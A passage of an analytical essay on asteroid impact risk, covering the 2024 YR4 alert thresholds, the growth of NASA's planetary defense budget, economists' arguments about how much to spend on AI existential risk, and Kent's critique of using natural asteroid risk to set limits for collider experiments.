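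NASA notified other US agencies on 28 January. The next day IAWN, which NASA coordinates, sent SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs its first warning outside an exercise. The warning gave an impact probability of 1.3 percent and a size of 40 to 90 m, and the UN office passed it to member states on 30 January. NASA chose not to publish a risk corridor, reasoning that a map of threatened places would hide the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass harmlessly.

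The asteroid now met the conditions for planning a space mission if it was over 50 m. SMPAG met on 5 February and decided that it was "premature to develop specific recommendations for space missions". It planned to reconsider in late April or May, when the asteroid would become too faint to observe. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance rather than orders, and SMPAG treated them that way. Some specialists still studied possible missions informally.

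The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked on 18 February 2025, at 3.1 percent according to CNEOS, 2.8 percent according to ESA and 2.3 percent according to NEODyS. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) called 3.1 percent the highest impact probability the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the figure, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. It was below 1 percent by 21 February. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000, and ended the alert.

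Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin write in *Enabling planetary defense* that the public saw "a plan to make a plan", with nobody clearly responsible for protecting the places at risk. They are right about responsibility, since neither IAWN nor SMPAG can order a mission. The phrase is less fair as a criticism of the decision to wait, because SMPAG expected much better information within three months and got it in three weeks. Waiting would have looked worse if the asteroid had faded from view while its impact probability was still a few percent. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, Kathryn Kumamoto, who leads planetary defense work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that waiting until the asteroid's return in 2028 would have left too little time to deflect it.

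### Why the probability rose before it fell

An asteroid's impact probability is the share of its possible paths that hit Earth. At first, those paths spread over an enormous region, and Earth takes up a tiny part of it. Each new observation rules out some paths and shrinks the region. If Earth is still inside, it takes up a larger share, so the probability rises. It keeps rising until the region no longer includes Earth, then drops quickly to zero. In the rare case of a real impact, it rises to 100 percent.

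Suppose the asteroid could cross Earth's neighborhood anywhere along a line 1.7 million km long, with every point equally likely. Earth's gravity pulls in passing objects, so at this asteroid's speed the planet acts as a target about 17,000 km wide. The chance of a hit is therefore 1 percent. Better measurements shorten the line to 550,000 km, with Earth still on it, and the chance becomes 3.1 percent. If they shorten it to 200,000 km, the chance becomes 8.5 percent if Earth is still on the line and zero if it isn't.

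The observations that cleared Earth left the Moon inside the uncertainty region, and its chance of being hit in 2032 also rose, to 3.8 percent. A further observation by the James Webb Space Telescope in May 2025 raised it to 4.3 percent, higher than the figure for Earth had ever been. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, calculated that an impact would release about 6.5 megatons, dig a crater about 1 km wide and throw some 100,000 tonnes of debris clear of the Moon's gravity, which could have endangered satellites. Yet the lunar figure triggered no formal alert, because the thresholds cover only impacts on Earth. Borzych notes that neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defense office is instructed to monitor impacts on the Moon.

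Webb observed the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to check how such a probability arises. The figures are for the asteroid's position in December 2032 along a line through Earth's neighborhood. Before the new observations, the best estimate was 269,000 km from Earth, give or take 23,000 km. Paths that would hit the Moon crossed the line between 257,870 and 260,500 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 4.2 percent of the curve lies in that range, very close to the published probability of 4.3 percent.

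The new observations moved the estimate to 280,610 km and cut the uncertainty to 720 km. The estimate was now 28 times the uncertainty away from the stretch that led to the Moon, so the probability of a lunar impact was effectively zero. If the estimate had landed in the middle of that stretch, the same improvement in precision would have raised the probability from 4 percent to about 93 percent. De Wit and colleagues expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's center and found no possible impact on Earth in the next 100 years.

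In early February 2025, Farnocchia simulated future observations to see how the impact probability might change. Most likely it would fall below 0.1 percent, but in the worst simulated case it passed 20 percent. Of 100 asteroids that reach 1 percent, about one will hit. Of those that reach 10 percent, about one in ten will hit. So no more than about ten of the original 100 can reach 10 percent, or more than one would be expected to hit. An IAWN warning therefore has at most about a one-in-ten chance of becoming a threat that calls for planning on the ground.

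### What the thresholds leave open

A threshold of 1 percent means accepting about 99 false alarms for every real impact. This makes sense if warning too late would be at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when the only action is a warning, because a false alarm takes up some telescope time and a few meetings and causes a few weeks of worried headlines. Farnocchia estimated that a 1 percent chance of impact from an object of this size should come up about once in 50 years, since such objects hit every 5,000 years and only one warning in a hundred is real. New telescopes may make alerts more frequent, partly by finding objects that were always there. Several specialists Borzych interviewed expected more cases at level 1 on the Torino scale, which now come up two or three times a year. Some estimates were as high as one a month. If false alarms became so common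 that people stopped listening, 1 percent might become too low.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) notes that SMPAG's thresholds do not cover decisions to launch anything, and it proposes higher thresholds for these more expensive steps. It recommends that the United States consider sending a spacecraft to inspect an asteroid when the probability of impact exceeds 1 percent, partly because the trip would be scientifically useful even if the asteroid proved harmless. For deflecting or destroying an asteroid, it proposes a probability above 10 percent and several other conditions. The mission would have to be feasible and much more likely to help than to make things worse, and further delay would have to reduce its chance of success substantially. The impact would also have to threaten roughly 100 or more deaths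 in the United States that evacuation could not prevent, or more damage to the US economy than the mission would cost.

The last condition shows most clearly that these are rules for spending money and effort and that they depend on who is paying. The risk corridor of 2024 YR4 crossed central Africa, southern Asia and parts of South America, but not the United States. For such cases, the working group recommended talking to other countries and set no threshold.

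Astronomers and analysts keep tracking an asteroid while its impact probability is below the warning threshold, as they did for the whole month in which the probability for 2024 YR4 rose from 0.05 to 1 percent. The threshold for starting to plan therefore can't be treated as the level below which a risk is acceptable, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to set a limit on AI risk.

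The thresholds also take little account of size. The same 1 percent applies to a 50 m object and a 1 km object, although the larger one could kill a quarter of humanity. A 0.9 percent chance of 2 billion deaths is 18 million expected deaths, but IAWN's rule would not require a warning. A rule designed to limit risk would set a lower threshold for larger objects. SMPAG said it wanted the thresholds to be simple and easy to understand, and a different probability for every size would be harder to follow.

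In practice, large objects get attention at much lower probabilities. The Palermo value of 2024 YR4 was above −2 from the beginning, which was enough for the three centers to alert one another and check their results before publishing. For an asteroid of that size and a possible impact eight years away, −2 corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 2,200. For a 1 km asteroid with the same lead time, the chance is about 1 in 2.3 million. The specialists' threshold is therefore about a thousand times lower for the larger object, while the official warning to governments still requires a 1 percent chance.

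### Does the policy neglect the worst case?

Risk combines the probability of an event with how bad it would be. In *The Worst Case*, the philosopher Joel Marks (2022) argues that planetary defense as a whole focuses on probability and neglects severity. He says officials concentrate on objects that could destroy a city because those are the most likely to hit, and make no serious preparation for an object of about 10 km, which could end civilization or the human species.

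His argument starts from facts that he says nobody disputes. An object of that size will almost certainly hit Earth one day if nobody stops it, and no one knows when. Telescopes might not detect it until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter, and it could then reach Earth in less than a year. Building a mission from scratch would take far longer, and only nuclear explosives could stop the object. Marks therefore wants nuclear devices ready to launch or already in position. The low probability of an impact doesn't reassure him much, because it reflects what people know. The object's path would be the same on both days, but the chance of an impact would seem tiny the day before astronomers discovered it and might be 100 percent the day after.

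He also appeals to a calculation by Jason Matheny, who assumes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by impact over the next century, a population of 10 billion and a defense system costing $20 billion. Even if humanity would die out in 1,000 years anyway, the system would cost $4,000 for each year of life it saved, compared with the $100,000 that US health programs commonly accept. Ten billion people living for 1,000 years make 10 trillion years of life, and a millionth of that is 10 million. Dividing $20 billion by 10 million gives $2,000, which doubles to $4,000 if the system works only half the time.

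The best reply begins with the fact that astronomers looked first for the most dangerous asteroids, the kilometer-sized objects of the Spaceguard goal. de Wit and colleagues attribute the later shift toward smaller objects to the progress of that search, and Kendal and colleagues report that most surveys find nothing over 1 km on course to hit Earth in the next century. Officials now worry about threats to cities because they have dealt with most of the larger danger. Marks is right that a survey does not move any asteroid, but a government has to decide where to spend money based on what it knows. A survey that finds no large asteroid on a collision course is a good reason not to build a weapon against one.

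Marks also reads some of his opponents unfairly. He quotes Chapman and Morrison's remark that a wise gambler "sticks with the straight odds" as a case of putting probability before consequences. But in the same passage they find that impacts pose a greater yearly threat to each individual than asbestos insulation and nuclear power do. That comparison already includes how many people an impact would kill.

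His case is weakest on the nuclear devices. He accepts that weapons kept ready for asteroids could be misused, but argues that any technology able to deflect a large object would also be dangerous, so waiting for a better one gains little. This may be true, but it does not show that the weapons would be safer than the asteroid. If having them ready raised the chance of a civilization-ending war by more than one in a million per century, they would add more danger than they could remove. Nobody can estimate their effect on the risk of war with anything like that precision.

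His argument holds up better for comets, which surveys cannot catalog in advance. Kendal and colleagues give the example of a comet about 5 km wide, discovered on 27 March 2020, that passed closest to Earth on 23 July, less than four months later. If such a comet were on a collision course, SMPAG's third threshold would be almost useless, because by the time astronomers were sure that the probability of impact had passed 1 percent, it would be too late to build a spacecraft and only an existing one could help.

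## What does spending on asteroids say about spending on AI risk?

No government keeps a spacecraft ready to deflect such a comet. Governments do pay for survey telescopes, orbit analysis and an occasional test mission, and economists have begun to use this spending as evidence of what people will give up to avoid a catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) argues that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its national income every year to make AI safer. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) expresses doubt that any society would pay so much and uses asteroid spending to test the point.

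### How NASA's budget grew

In 2008 NASA spent $3.3 million on near-Earth objects, less than its headquarters spent on staff travel, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Congress had set the 140 m goal three years earlier without adding money for it. Casey Dreier is chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The figures below up to 2019 are Dreier's, and those for 2024 and 2028 come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

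| Fiscal year | Planetary defense budget | Of which, the main space mission |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3 million | none |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | none |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | none |
| 2019 | $157 million | DART, $98 million |
| 2024 | $297 million | NEO Surveyor, $256 million |
| 2026 | about $338 million | NEO Surveyor, $300 million |
| 2028 (projected) | $81 million | NEO Surveyor, $37 million |

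The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, $34 million more than the White House requested. The table's 2026 total is an estimate, assuming Congress also approved the $38 million that the White House requested for the rest of the program. The resulting $338 million is about one dollar per American for the year, and 1.4 percent of NASA's budget.

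Nearly all the growth since 2014 has gone into two spacecraft. Excluding NEO Surveyor, the 2024 budget was $41 million, almost exactly what the whole program received ten years earlier. Once that telescope is in space, the total should fall by about three-quarters. The White House's 2027 request would cut NASA's science budget by 46 percent but keep NEO Surveyor (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). Committees in both houses had rejected the deep cuts, but by mid-November Congress had not passed a 2027 budget (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

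Dreier attributes the growth mainly to changes in NASA's plans for astronauts, not to the size of the danger. The arguments for an asteroid survey were the same in 2005, when nobody paid for one, as in 2019. In 2010 the White House canceled a program to return people to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid instead. The same budget asked for a fivefold increase in asteroid searches, partly to find asteroids to visit. The next doubling, in the budget for 2014, came with a plan to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. The Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013 probably played no part, because the White House had already settled that request.

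DART followed a similar pattern. Congress began to fund it before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects this was because the Maryland laboratory that would build it had no other planetary mission lined up after the one it was finishing. This is an inference from timing and the wording of budget documents, and a National Research Council report that recommended more spending also came out in 2010. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* summarizes the general claim on a slide, which states that "external events drive policy" while "internal events drive funding."

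### Three ways to justify the money

NASA's studies need a value of a statistical life to compare the cost of an asteroid search with the deaths it would prevent. This value is the amount a society is willing to pay per death averted when it reduces small risks to many people. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies commonly use about $10 million or a little more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

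The asteroid search that Stokes and colleagues recommended in 2017 would prevent about 100 casualties a year worldwide and cost at most $2 billion. If preventing a casualty is worth $10 million, the benefit would be $1 billion a year and would cover the cost in two years. But Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so only about four of the 100 casualties would be American. If the US government counted only those, covering the cost would take nearly fifty years.

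In a 2010 report, the National Research Council preferred to call planetary defense a form of insurance. Homeowners insure against fire although they don't expect one soon, and the council thought it prudent to treat asteroids the same way. It noted that the United States spent well over $100 million a year on earthquake research and preparation, while earthquakes killed an average of about 20 people a year. Three-quarters of those deaths were from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. The spending comes to at least $5 million for each expected death.

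The same report estimated that impacts kill an average of just under 100 people a year worldwide, including four or five Americans. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on the search, a little under $1 million for each expected American death, so asteroids looked neglected compared with earthquakes. They no longer do, because today's budget comes to about $80 million for each expected American death if the toll is still about 100. The comparison is rough because earthquake spending also protects buildings and neither figure measures how many deaths the spending prevents.

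The insurance comparison explains why people might pay for protection against something unlikely, but not how much they should pay. The committee called that a question for politicians and offered them three "somewhat arbitrary" levels of annual spending. With $10 million, NASA could keep its existing surveys and radar going but would never reach the 140 m goal. With $50 million, it could reach the goal by 2030 using a telescope on the ground. With $250 million, it could also test a deflection in space. Spending has since passed the highest level, at least before adjusting for inflation. The committee also pointed out that ordinary insurance pays out after a loss, whereas this money goes entirely into preventing one.

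A more ambitious calculation does produce a premium. In 2015 the British astronomer Martin Rees told a journalist that it would be worth spending $1 billion a year on asteroid defense. Boslough (2019) explains his reasoning in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*. Rees imagined an impact every few million years that killed a billion people and cost a decade of the world's economic output, about $1,000 trillion. Valuing each life at $3 million adds $3,000 trillion, for a total of $4,000 trillion. One such disaster every 4 million years would cost an average of $1 billion a year.

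Boslough accepts that planetary defense needs this kind of analysis but doubts the dollar value it puts on a life. The governments that pay several million dollars to prevent a death are mostly in rich countries, where voters demand the spending or courts enforce it. An older study he cites found that antibiotics at 25 cents a treatment could prevent most of the world's 3.6 million yearly deaths from pneumonia, and nobody was paying for them. In 2014 European rescue patrols in the Mediterranean saved about 100,000 migrants for roughly $1,000 each, and the European Union then cut the funding. Most of the people NASA's program protects are foreigners, many of them poor, and one of Boslough's colleagues joked that 95 percent of its cost was "foreign aid".

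Boslough's other objection concerns the largest impacts. The famines, migrations and wars that might follow one could matter more than the blast, and no one can estimate them. People may also value the human race more than the sum of its members' lives. If that value is infinite, any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, and no budget for preventing it is too large, even one that ruins the economy. Boslough therefore counts expected deaths, treating every life as equal, but admits that this method starts to fail when the stakes are highest. Jones's calculation for AI deals entirely with stakes that high.

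### Jones's case for spending 1 percent of GDP on AI risk

Jones begins with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The country lost nearly 4 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) as people avoided work, travel and shops. Many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 0.3 percent or more, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be sensible. Jones calls the comparison limited and does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison is also not quite equal, because the 0.3 percent died despite the sacrifice, and more people would have died without it.

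The value of a statistical life gives Jones a firmer argument. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of GDP for a year, about $85,000. Spread over one or two decades, Jones reckons, that could justify 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the money removed the risk completely. Nobody expects it to, so Jones built a model to allow for spending that works only in part. A single catastrophe either happens at the end of ten years or doesn't, and the chance that it does is

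(1 − φ) δ₀ + φ δ₀ e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, x is yearly spending and α reflects how well the spending works. In the central case, the risk is 1 percent and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. Jones gives no weight to future generations. He also lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million because people will be ten years older when the danger comes.

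In this case, the model's best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran the model ten million times with random values for the risk (0 to 2 percent), the share of the risk that can be removed (0 to 100 percent), and the value of life ($5 million to $15 million). The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or the spending did little.

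These results look too high by Jones's own figures. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's income. Spending 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's income. It removes only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40 percent of a year's income, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The March 2025 version seems to weigh ten years of risk reduction against one year's spending. If all ten years of spending are counted, the first dollar in the central case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the random runs would probably also give zero.

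The case for spending 1 percent of GDP can be made without the model, though. Over ten years, it would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it lowers everyone's chance of death by 0.085 percentage points, which would mean cutting a 1 percent risk by about a twelfth. In Jones's central case, it would lower the chance by only 0.033 points. But Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a 5 percent risk and the same assumptions about how well spending works, the reduction would be 0.17 points, worth about twice its cost. So the conclusion depends on the size of the risk and how far spending would reduce it, neither of which anyone has measured.

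Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raises further doubts in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He points out that COVID-19 caused deaths that people could count, whereas an AI catastrophe is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also questions whether safety spending is separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop AI. For comparison, he notes that the United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change. Investment in AI was about 1 percent of GDP when he wrote, the same as Jones's minimum for safety spending.

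### Chevalier's test

Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but she objects that neither COVID-19 nor the rules that use a value of a statistical life involve human extinction, and that in both cases whoever reduces the risk gets most of the benefit. Someone who stays at home during a pandemic mainly protects their own household, and a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevents human extinction also saves every other country. Asteroids resemble AI in both respects, so she asked how much the United States has spent to reduce asteroid risk.

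She uses a yearly chance of 1 in 700,000 for an impact that might end civilization and 1 in 20,000 for one that could destroy a city. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so she multiplies the second figure by 0.02. The combined risk is 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that planetary defense has halved this risk, which over ten years lowers it by 12 in a million. Among 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 lives saved. NASA spent less than $2 billion on planetary defense from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, and she rounds the cost up generously to $3 billion. Each American life saved then cost about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. She concludes from this evidence that people spend far less to avoid a catastrophe than the standard value of life implies they should.

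Two steps in this calculation make the number of lives much too large. First, it treats the destruction of a city as the death of all 340 million Americans. The 40 km blast radius from NASA's 2003 study would cover 175,000 people on average in the United States, or one American in 2,000. Even a direct hit on New York would leave most of the country alive. Strikes of this kind make up two-fifths of her total risk but should add almost nothing to it.

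Her figure of 1 in 700,000 is the rate for all large asteroids, without accounting for the surveys that have found about 95 percent of them. Most of those discoveries came before the $3 billion in spending that she counts. The National Research Council reported in 2010 that NASA was close to finding 90 percent. Money spent after 2015 could reduce only the risk that remained by then.

The table shows how her figure depends on these steps. The changes in the first four rows are cumulative, and the last row is a separate estimate based on the residual risk in NASA's 2017 study.

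| Assumption | American lives saved in ten years | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's calculation | 4,100 | $0.7 million |
| A city-destroying impact kills only people near it | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| Only the undiscovered 5 percent of large objects matter | 120 | $25 million |
| A global impact kills a quarter of Americans, not all of them | 30 | $100 million |
| NASA's 180 casualties a year, halved for ten years | 38 | $78 million |

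In the last row, halving 180 casualties a year prevents 90 a year, or 900 over ten years. At a total cost of $3 billion, that is $3.3 million per casualty prevented worldwide. About 38 of the 900 would be Americans, so if the United States counts only them, it paid $78 million for each. Chevalier found that Americans had paid a tenth of the usual value of a life, but the corrected figure is about ten times the usual value.

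The corrected figure is rough too. The real cost was probably closer to $1.5 billion than $3 billion, which would lower the figure to about $39 million. The benefit may also last much longer than ten years, since a catalog stays useful for decades and the knowledge from DART won't disappear. If the risk stayed at half its former level for a century, each American life saved would cost about $8 million, close to what US agencies normally pay. Chevalier assumed the halving was permanent but counted only ten years of it.

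Her conclusion that spending is too low therefore holds only if Americans value foreign lives as much as their own. The worldwide figure of $3.3 million is less than half Jones's $7.5 million. But the value of a statistical life rises with income, and Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as high as American ones. Most of the people in the worldwide figure live in much poorer countries, so $3.3 million may be more than they would pay to protect themselves. So her calculation doesn't show that societies undervalue their own survival.

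Asteroid spending also doesn't show how much people would pay to avoid extinction. Boslough puts the current risk from a 10 km asteroid at zero, because astronomers would already have found one on a collision course. The impacts still in question would kill between zero and a few billion people. The only asteroid spending that clearly bought a large reduction in global risk was the search for kilometer-sized objects. Even if NASA had spent $10 million a year on that search for a decade, it would have paid less than $5,000 for each expected death removed from the estimate. People might have been willing to pay far more, so this low price is little evidence of the most they would pay.

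### Does the budget reflect what people want?

Chevalier offers two explanations for low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the deaths in it, or they may care a great deal but find it hard to judge a one-in-a-million danger, and so put too little pressure on politicians. She cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 60 percent of American adults placed asteroid defense at the top of NASA's priorities and only 9 percent thought the agency should not do it. The poll counts against the idea that people don't care, but Pew didn't ask anyone to give up other programs or pay more tax, and planetary defense still gets less than 2 percent of NASA's money.

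Both explanations assume that spending responds to some belief about the danger, accurate or not, which is hard to reconcile with the budget's history. Between 2008 and 2024 the budget grew ninetyfold, while surveys kept lowering the estimate of the remaining danger. Slowly growing public awareness of the risk might explain this pattern, but Dreier's account, in which astronauts needed destinations and a laboratory needed work, fits the dates better. A budget that grows for these reasons is poor evidence of how much anyone values a life. It shows that Congress will pay about a dollar per American each year for a program that most people like and hardly anyone opposes.

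Inferring a tolerable level of AI risk from current spending on AI safety would have the same problem. A small budget could mean that people accept the danger, that they haven't understood it, or that no agency or company has had its own reason to ask for more.

### Leaving the cost to others

Chevalier's other explanation is free-riding, where people leave others to pay for something because they will benefit from it either way. NASA and the European Space Agency account for nearly all the world's spending on asteroid defense. Europe's largest contribution is Hera, a spacecraft that will examine the asteroid DART hit. It cost about $398 million over several years. Even at $193 million a year, which Chevalier considers a generous estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States. She says other countries spend almost nothing.

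The United States doesn't behave like a free-rider. A government that cared only about its own citizens would stop once saving one more of them cost more than about $10 million, and on the corrected figures the United States has probably gone past that point. It can do so partly because the whole program is cheap. The National Research Council observed that a single country could deal with the hazard, because one successful deflection protects everyone on Earth, so free-riding matters less if one country is willing to pay for the entire job.

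AI is different in this respect, because one careful country can't protect the rest. If the United States found a way to make AI systems safer, other countries might adopt it without paying for it, much as everyone benefits from an asteroid catalog. But if the United States slowed its AI development, Chevalier warns, others might speed up to win the profits, and the world might be no safer. Poorer countries would have the strongest reason to speed up, since the extra income would mean more to them. Countries have no similar financial reason to leave an asteroid on course.

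### What the asteroid budget implies for AI

A simple way to apply the asteroid budget to AI would be to spend in proportion to the risk. With 95 percent of the large objects found, the yearly chance of a global impact from an undiscovered one is about 1 in 14 million. A 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 14,000 times as high. Multiplying the 2026 planetary defense budget of $338 million by 14,000 gives nearly $5 trillion a year, a sixth of the US economy. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as an asteroid impact would get $338 million from the same rule. The asteroid budget can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

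Jones's minimum of 1 percent of GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 800 times what NASA spends on planetary defense. Spending on AI safety has no official total, and any total would depend on what counts, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. If governments and companies together spent $3 billion a year on AI safety, that would be about a hundredth of Jones's minimum. Chevalier observed in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept planetary defense in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

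The effects of extra spending are also harder to predict for AI than for asteroids. In 2010 the National Research Council told Congress what $10 million, $50 million or $250 million a year would buy for planetary defense, including specific telescopes and dates. Chevalier thinks space agencies may eventually be almost certain of deflecting an asteroid found years before impact. No one can offer Congress a comparable list for AI. Jones assumes how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk, and changing that assumption can move the optimal spending in his model from a sixth of the economy to nothing.

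## Can natural impact risk set the limit for a risk that people create?

To argue that a particle collider was safe, some physicists compared its risk with the risk from asteroids. They reasoned that humanity already lives with a small natural chance of extinction by impact, so it can also live with a smaller artificial one. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses this reasoning as the "asteroid test" and argues against it. More recently, a prominent computer scientist has made the same comparison for AI.

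### How the test works

An asteroid about 10 km wide hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the yearly chance is about 1 in 100 million. Such an impact would probably wipe out a large share of all species, and humans could well be among them. Kent divides the figure by up to ten because some people might survive. Under the test, a human-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. A more cautious version requires it to be far below that.

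The collider was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started up in 2000, newspapers asked whether it could destroy the planet. In the scenario physicists examined most closely, a collision creates a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter. If strangelets were long-lived and negatively charged, one could fuse with ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this was impossible, but one group at Brookhaven and another at CERN, the European laboratory planning similar experiments, also looked for evidence in nature.

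Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. The Brookhaven group used this fact to calculate upper bounds on the chance that the RHIC particle collider would cause a catastrophe during its planned ten years of operation. The bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. The CERN group calculated a bound of 2 in 100 million from the rate at which stars explode. These are the highest risks that fit the observations, and the true risk may well be zero.

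Kent reports that several people who shaped policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed versions of the asteroid test as a reason to accept these bounds. But the CERN group's bound, spread over ten years, comes to 2 in a billion a year, twice the test's limit. The Brookhaven group's most cautious bound comes to 1 in a million a year, a thousand times the limit, and only its least cautious bound is within the limit.

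### Kent's objections

Kent's main objection is that an unavoidable natural danger does not entitle anyone to impose an easily avoidable one. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway, but a company that killed 10,000 people a year, none of whom had agreed to the risk, could not excuse itself by saying that the extra deaths were negligible compared with the natural ones.

A defender of the test could answer that the company's victims actually die, while a 1-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly harm no one. That may be a good reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't depend on asteroids, since it would be just as good if none ever hit Earth.

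The test also assumes that people either can't reduce the risk from asteroids or have decided that it is small enough to leave alone. Kent pointed out in 2003 that scientists were already working on countermeasures. Boslough estimates that surveys have since reduced the risk from a 10 km asteroid to zero. If the limit followed the remaining natural risk, it would have dropped to the risk from large comets, and a collider that was acceptable in 1990 might now be unacceptable because of a telescope survey. A limit kept at the old rate would be based on a danger that people mostly no longer face.

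The natural rate is in dispute. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, compares two estimates of the chance that an asteroid will end humanity in the next century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in a million, or 1 in 100 million per year. The French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, using the record of impacts on the Moon, puts it at 1 in 300 million, or 1 in 30 billion per year. Anyone who applies the asteroid test has to choose between limits that differ by a factor of 300.

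Kent doesn't dismiss the test altogether. He found that many thoughtful people considered some version of it reasonable and equally thoughtful people considered it irrational. He concludes that nobody can use it to justify a risk to everyone while opinion is so divided.

### Kent's stricter limits

Kent prefers to start from expected deaths. With the 6 billion people alive in 2003, a 1.6-in-10-billion chance of killing everyone is one expected death. An experiment certain to kill one person would not be harmless, so Kent argues that a catastrophe risk must be well below this level to count as negligible. The CERN group's bound of 2 in 100 million corresponds to up to 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious bound to up to 60,000.

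Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, since Americans face about a 2-in-100-million chance each year of dying in a shark attack and hardly anyone worries about it. Kent replies with two principles from risk analysis. People generally prefer a certain small loss to a small chance of a huge loss with the same average, which is why they buy insurance. And a society doesn't regard the thousandth death in a disaster as less bad than the first. If both principles hold, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would set the limit somewhere below ten deaths.

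Kent derives a yearly limit from British rules on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board told operators to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed to a waste site until it was below 1 in a million a year. The accidents it considered would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent reads the rule as a 1-in-a-million yearly limit on killing about five, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by 6 billion people gives a limit on extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion, a million times stricter than the asteroid test.

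Kent then also counts the people who would never be born. If 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, inhabited the Earth for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number alive at any one time. Counting them equally with living people lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admits this step is controversial, partly because it is unclear who bears the loss when someone is never born.

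Even the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ depends on a choice that the nuclear waste rule does not settle. The board wrote the rule to protect the individuals most at risk, and extinction gives everyone on Earth the same chance of dying. Applied to each person's risk, the rule would permit an extinction risk of up to 1 in a million a year, a billion times looser than Kent's figure and a thousand times looser than the asteroid test. Kent's reading makes more sense to anyone who thinks that killing everybody is much worse than killing five people, but then the limit comes more from that belief than from the rule.

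### Would such limits stop science?

Kent accepts in part the objection that he counts the harm from colliders but leaves out the benefit. Colliders advance physics, and there is some chance, perhaps no smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, that a discovery will one day save a great many lives. But he argues that benefits can justify taking a risk without making it negligible, and that the laboratories had told the public the collider risk was negligible.

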